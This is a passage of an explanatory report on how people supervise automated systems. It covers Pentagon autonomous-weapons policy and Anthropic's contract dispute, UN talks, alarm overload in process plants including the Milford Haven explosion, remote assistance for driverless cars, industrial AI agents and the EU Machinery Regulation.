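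President Trump issued a memorandum in June directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists its four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance means that systems should be reliable and controllable, and accountability includes a ban on using AI for unlawful surveillance. The memorandum also orders the defence secretary to update department policy. Requiring a weapon to be controllable is much looser than requiring a person to approve its actions, since a person can control a weapon by being able to switch it off.

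No new version of Directive 3000.09 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and Oliverio still cited the 2023 version as the rule in September. In a memo on 30 November, the Pentagon set deadlines for creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to begin operating by October 2027. The memo covers careers in robotics, the choice of a commander and talks with Congress, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Vincent mentions no new weapons policy. The Pentagon is therefore building an organisation for autonomous weapons under rules that one of its senior officials considers out of date.

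Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over rewriting them completely. The definitions determine which systems go through senior review. A weapon can count as semi-autonomous if an officer clicks "accept" on every target, even though a machine has in effect chosen them.

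### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

An AI company can also try to restrict military use through its contracts. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to supply models for classified networks, and its model Claude has powered Maven's language features. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When Anthropic and the Pentagon renegotiated their contract in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to drop those limits and allow "any lawful use", according to CSIS, but Anthropic refused.

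The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). SpaceX and Google have also agreed to supply classified networks. Anthropic's court challenge to the label had produced mixed results by the time CSIS published its analysis.

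The Pentagon reasonably objects to letting a supplier decide how an elected government fights its wars. Anthropic can reply that no company has to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and that US law has no general ban on autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include them. The dispute also shows that a supplier can achieve little alone when competitors are willing to take its place.

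Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons wouldn't have affected most of what Maven does. US forces reportedly used Claude through Maven in the Iran war, and the Pentagon says people made the decisions. Under a ban on fully autonomous weapons, software can still suggest 5,000 targets a day, as long as a person approves each one. Whether that approval is meaningful depends on how much time and information the person has and whether they are free to refuse. Anthropic and the Pentagon were not arguing about those conditions.

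### The UN talks of autumn 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block what most want. On 4 September 2026, an expert group adopted a report on its three years of work, its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next.

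UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting them at the Geneva conference, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The proposal failed, and activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States.

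The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement. The expert group has two years to "elaborate" an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one now. States have gone beyond discussion by agreeing to draft an instrument, but none has accepted a new obligation.

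The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. These rules would require far more human control than Directive 3000.09 does, but not human approval of every shot. For example, a ship could defend itself automatically against missiles, within limits on where and for how long. Software that only recommends targets largely falls outside the talks, so even a strong treaty might not change how long an officer using Maven has to review a target before accepting it.

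## Industry, vehicles and robots: supervising physical actions

A robot arm's controller typically measures the position of each joint and corrects its motor about 1,000 times a second. In the 30 seconds a reviewer might spend on one request, the controller makes about 30,000 corrections to each joint. If a person had to approve every correction, the arm would sag or swing into something.

A person can therefore approve only something larger than a movement. This might be a task, such as unloading a lorry; a set point, the value a controller has to hold, such as 180°C in a reactor; or an exception, when the machine meets a situation it can't handle alone. Sheridan's supervisory control was designed for this kind of work, and factories and refineries have used it for decades.

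### The layers of a process plant

Suppose a chemical reactor gives off heat and has to stay at 180°C. An automatic controller opens and closes a cooling valve to keep it there, and nobody approves those adjustments. If the temperature reaches 190°C, an alarm sounds. The operator looks for the cause, perhaps a failing pump, and starts the spare. If the temperature reaches 200°C anyway, a safety system cuts off the feed without human approval. Engineers normally give that system its own sensors, computer and valves, so that a fault that disables the controller doesn't also disable the safety system.

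*Demystifying Alarm Management Standards*, an industry white paper, describes the alarm and the operator's response as one layer of protection among several. Designers estimate how often each layer fails. Suppose the controller loses the temperature once a year, the operator fails to respond properly one time in ten, and the shutdown fails one time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, the expected number of accidents a year is

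1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000 years. If a flood of alarms makes the operator fail nine times in ten, the figure rises to 0.009, or one in about 111 years. The white paper warns that some plants assume an unrealistic failure rate for their operators, especially where alarms arrive faster than anyone can manage. The shutdown system may then be too weak for the risk it has to cover.

### Why the shutdown system asks nobody

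Some faults develop faster than a person can diagnose them. Even when there is enough time, the operator may already have misread the situation, which could be why the temperature reached 200°C. She also has a reason to hesitate, because she may lose a day's production and will have to explain the shutdown to her manager.

She usually has little to judge anyway. In most plants stopping is safer than continuing, so an unnecessary shutdown costs money, while failing to shut down when needed may kill people. Stopping does carry some danger, because sudden stops strain equipment and restarting is risky. But the trade-off is clear enough for engineers to decide in advance when a plant should shut down.

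As in trading, people are more useful for approving actions that add risk, such as restarting a plant after a shutdown or switching off a safety system for maintenance. Those decisions are rare and can wait an hour. Operators could reasonably let an AI agent adjust a set point within limits, but it shouldn't be able to change the temperature at which a reactor shuts down.

### How many alarms one operator can handle

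Control room operators faced approval fatigue long before programmers did, because alarms are easy to add in software. The usual limits on alarms come from EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) and the American standard ISA-18.2. *Alarm Systems*, better known as EEMUA 191 and now in its fourth edition, is a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. The figures below come from summaries by the engineering companies ABB and Emerson and by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE).

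| Situation | Alarms per operator |
|---|---|
| Target for steady running | Fewer than one in ten minutes |
| Most that one person can manage over the long term | 12 an hour |
| Target for the first ten minutes after a major upset | Fewer than ten |
| Alarm flood | More than ten in ten minutes, until the rate drops below five |

The numbers are closer to rules of thumb than to experimental results. Emerson notes that they are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents.

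Many plants don't meet the alarm targets. The target for steady running works out at 144 alarms a day, but the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives averages of 1,200 a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation, or one every 43 seconds. At peak times, power plants had 350 in ten minutes. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) gives more encouraging figures. Of 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals, about a third met the target for normal running, and about another quarter had a manageable one or two alarms every ten minutes.

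These limits are far below the 120 requests an hour that a reviewer could answer at 30 seconds each. Alarms take more work than approvals, because by IChemE's definition each one indicates a problem that requires the operator to act. But an operator who also supervises AI agents has to divide her attention between alarms and requests. If she already gets six alarms an hour, and a request takes as much care as an alarm, she can handle about six requests an hour, so ten agents that each ask once an hour would be too many.

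### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

Early on a Sunday, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disrupted several units. Staff spent the next few hours trying to steady them. A valve that should have let liquid out of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid backed up, entered the pipes leading to the flare (the chimney where a refinery burns off waste gas), and broke one of them. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded at 1:23 p.m., injuring 26 people.

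In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, according to the official investigation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, about 25 times the target rate that EEMUA's guide later set for the period after an upset. The investigators also found that the alarms were poorly prioritised, so the display gave the operators little help in choosing which to read.

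Besides the alarms, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists as causes poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and screens that gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. An operator with only one alarm to deal with might still have misjudged the problem at first, because the valve reading was wrong, but she would have had time to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving, and to stop the feed.

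The 275 alarms were mostly symptoms of a few faults, so showing the operators those faults would have helped more than adding operators. AI agents can create the same problem if a single misunderstanding leads fifty of them to ask for approval at once. If the system grouped those requests by cause, the reviewer would have only one decision to make.

### When a driverless car asks for help

Driverless cars have no operator on board, but the companies that run them employ people in remote offices to help when a car's software can't determine what to do. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works, and their replies show that they divide the job in very different ways.

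Aurora's driverless lorries request help from a remote specialist when they meet, for example, an unusual road closure. The specialist can offer only information or advice, and the lorry acts on it "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility comes closest to an approval gate. When a driving choice may fall outside the behaviour the company approved in advance, its staff can suggest the choice or approve one the vehicle proposes. The vehicle still checks the decision against road conditions and can reject or delay it.

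According to its reply, Tesla gives its staff more power. They can change the car's path or nudge it forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it themselves at up to 10 mph, but they can take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, says it doesn't use remote drivers. It has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February nobody had used it outside training.

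A Waymo car keeps driving while it waits for a person to answer its request for help. Answers usually take seconds, but the car resolves the vast majority of requests before one arrives. Many of these requests are therefore closer to requests for advice than for permission. If no help comes, the car is designed to find a place to pull over, while Aurora's lorries would leave the freeway.

### How many cars one person serves

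Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per person on duty, more than the 20 to 30 agents per employee in the banking forecasts. The fleet had grown to 4,488 by November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), but Waymo does not appear to have published a more recent staff figure.

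Waymo also reported more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or at most 106 seconds per ride, including idle time and jobs such as checking whether a car is clean. That is too little time for them to approve every turn and lane change.

Whether 43 cars is too many for one person depends on how often they send requests, as the earlier fan-out formula implies. If each car sends one an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds, the person is busy 36% of the time. At four requests an hour per car, each hour would bring 86 minutes of work. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars send requests, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo argues that the number would reveal trade secrets and is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. Both claims may be true, but outsiders need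 the number to judge whether the staff are overloaded.

Zoox, which is owned by Amazon, monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, adds people, moves requests to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. This is a sensible way to handle overload, but few companies that use software agents have said they would do the same.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to wait. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving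 System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), but has not yet determined the cause.

All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office thinks this incident casts doubt on that. The doubt is justified only for some kinds of advice. A car can reject a suggested path into a cyclist it has detected, but rejecting a wrong answer is much harder when the car requested help because it couldn't determine the answer itself. The senator's office also wonders whether the agent had a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. A foreign licence seems unlikely, since Waymo's overseas staff work in the Philippines.

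The car was already doing the right thing when it sent the question. A wrong "yes" would have delayed it by perhaps a minute and a wrong "no" could have killed a child, yet either answer needed only one person. Waymo could require a second person to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus. It could also plant test questions to measure how often its staff answer this question wrongly.

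Remote staff probably aren't the cause of most such incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, federal regulators opened an inquiry in November into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles after many had passed stopped school buses, mostly following a software update meant to prevent it. Human drivers do this too, and in one Austin case five other vehicles passed the same bus as a Waymo.

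Referring only exceptions to people also depends on the car detecting them. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Neither the ban nor the recalls that followed has been linked to a mistake by remote staff. If a car misclassifies a closed lane as open, nothing prompts it to request help, so even a skilled reviewer has no chance to correct the error.

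### Why waiting is harder in motion

Files stay as they are while an approval gate holds a shell command, but a car at 65 mph travels 290 metres during a ten-second review, so the reviewer's answer applies to a place the car has already left.

Much of the public argument has been about latency, the time a signal takes to travel. Waymo's median one-way latency is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The senator's office objects to the difference and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Such delays are a serious concern when staff drive a car remotely, but when they only advise it, the extra tenth of a second matters much less than the seconds they need to look at the scene and decide.

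An instruction can also become outdated within moments. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then something briefly hid the officer from view. Software can use a digital fingerprint to check that a payment hasn't changed since someone approved it, but it can't keep conditions at a crossroads from changing after an instruction is given.

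Emergencies leave even less time for a person to step in. In January 2026, a child ran into the path of a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car, travelling at 17 mph, braked by itself but still hit the child, who had minor injuries. After the impact, a remote agent helped by calling the emergency services and giving the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

For an approval gate to work on a machine, the machine needs a state in which it can wait safely for at least as long as the answer takes. Engineers of driverless cars call the state they aim for a "minimal risk condition". Not every machine has a good one:

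| Machine | What happens if it stops | Can it wait for approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | It blocks an aisle | Usually, for as long as necessary |
| Robot arm | It may drop a load or keep someone pinned | Yes, if engineers have planned how it stops |
| Car on a city street | It holds up traffic | For a short time |
| Lorry on a freeway | Someone may drive into it | Only after it has left the road |
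| Power grid | Customers lose electricity | No, because supply has to match demand every second |

The senator's office argues that a car must depend on its remote staff if it pulls over when it loses contact with them. Such a car does need them to finish the journey, but it may still be safe without them if it can reach the roadside on its own. The companies have given the public little evidence of how reliably their cars can do this.

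### AI agents in plants, grids and laboratories

By 2025, industrial companies had begun to give AI agents some control, mostly in narrow jobs. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that year that several of its agents were helping to run a gas plant in Saudi Arabia for the oil company Aramco. The agents adjust the process that strips acidic gases out of natural gas, and the companies reported that it now uses 10–15% less steam and less of the absorbing chemical. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning and are not language models. They work in the lowest layer of control, where people never approved individual adjustments, and they reduced how often operators had to step in. The savings are the companies' own figures and are little evidence of how the agents would behave in a rare emergency.

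Power grid operators have mainly used language models to read documents. In July 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of software called Genie that analyses reports of equipment outages, which staff had been searching by hand. People still decide what to do about an outage, but they could be misled if the software misses a report, much as a bad summary could mislead an officer choosing targets.

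Laboratories have gone further. In a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described in February 2026, the model GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein, and a robotic laboratory tested them. Software checked that the equipment could carry out each design, while people prepared and handled the ingredients and improved the procedure. Approving every mixture at 30 seconds each would have taken 300 hours and achieved little, because a bad mixture wasted only a tiny amount of liquid. Giving a model the same freedom would be reckless in a laboratory that handled dangerous viruses. There, a person should at least approve the list of materials and the kinds of experiment.

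Security agencies have advised more caution where a mistake could hurt someone. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several other countries published principles for using AI in industrial control. The agencies advise keeping people involved in decisions and warn that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. An operator who only watches an AI system run a plant may lose the skill to run it by hand.

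### What the EU will require from 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers autonomous mobile machines such as driverless tractors, diggers and warehouse vehicles, but not ordinary cars and lorries, which have their own approval rules. It defines autonomous machines as those that carry out their safety functions without an operator's constant involvement, and it doesn't require a person to approve what they do.

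Where relevant, though, the manufacturer has to provide a "supervisory function" that lets a person supervise the machine remotely. It must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is working and moving, and alert her when a dangerous or unforeseen situation needs her attention. She may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only when she can see the area where the machine works, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are operating. The machine must not run if the function is switched off.

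A farmer could therefore supervise a driverless tractor from her kitchen without approving each row it ploughs. If the tractor stops in front of a fallen branch, she has to look at the field before restarting it. The regulation also requires a machine whose behaviour changes through learning to stay within its defined task and movement space, a limit much like a payment mandate.

The text sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. A company could assign one person 40 tractors and still satisfy the design rules, even if ten of them sent an alert in the same minute. The employer decides how many one person can handle, and has a financial incentive to set the number high because it would have to pay for a second supervisor.
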